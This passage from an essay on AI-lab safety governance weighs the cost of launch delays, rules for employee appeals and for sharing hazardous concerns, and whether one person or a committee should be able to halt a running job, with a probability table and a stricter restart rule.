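The three-day delay would still cost money. If the company loses $5 million in sales each day, the second test costs $15 million, which is worth spending if the test has more than a 1.5% chance of preventing a $1 billion accident. These figures are guesses, but to write them down, both sides have to say how likely they think the accident is. A delay can also help a less careful competitor, and that effect is harder to estimate. It matters most for long delays and very little for a delay of three days.

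Some employees will object out of habit or because they dislike the product. The company should be able to deal with most of these objections by requiring some evidence before an appeal holds up a launch, refusing a second hold over the same facts, and ending the hold after five working days unless the panel or the board extends it. It should not punish employees who lose an appeal. The NRC's ten cases a year suggest that most people don't start a formal dispute with their employer lightly.

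Leaks are a harder problem, because a well-written concern about a biological weapon may itself be dangerous, and more people learn of it at every step. The evaluator can put the hazardous details in a separate annex, open only to the people who must judge them, while the log records that the concern exists and the deadline for answering it. The rules have to specify in advance who may see what. Otherwise, after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 for alleged mishandling of information, a careful employee may decide it is safest not to write the concern down.

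### One person or a committee

Someone also needs the authority to stop work that is already running. If one person has it, they can act at any hour, and everyone knows whom to call. But that person may be timid or mistaken, or may report to the executive who wants the work to continue. A committee is harder to intimidate, but it takes time to assemble, and each member can leave the unpleasant decision to the others.

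Suppose three people independently judge whether to stop a run, and each would stop a dangerous run 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time.

| Who can stop the run | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 80% | 10% |
| Two of the three, by vote | 90% | 3% |
| Any one of the three | 99% | 27% |

A two-out-of-three committee vote misses fewer dangerous runs and stops fewer safe ones than one person deciding alone, but only if the committee can meet in time. Letting any one of the three members stop a run catches almost every dangerous run but also interrupts more than a quarter of the safe ones. A compromise is to let any one member pause a run for up to 24 hours and require two votes to keep it stopped for longer. Most false alarms would then delay a run by a day at most.

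As with the three lines of defense, these percentages hold only if the three people don't all rely on the same summary from the team running the test, so at least one of them should look at the original records before voting.

The rule for restarting work should be stricter than the rule for stopping it, because letting an attack begin is worse than wasting some computing time on an unnecessary pause. Someone outside the team that runs the work should have to approve the restart in writing, after reading every open concern about it. Under this rule, the person at OpenAI who allowed the tests to resume on July 7 would have had to read what one team saw in May and what the responders found on June 27.
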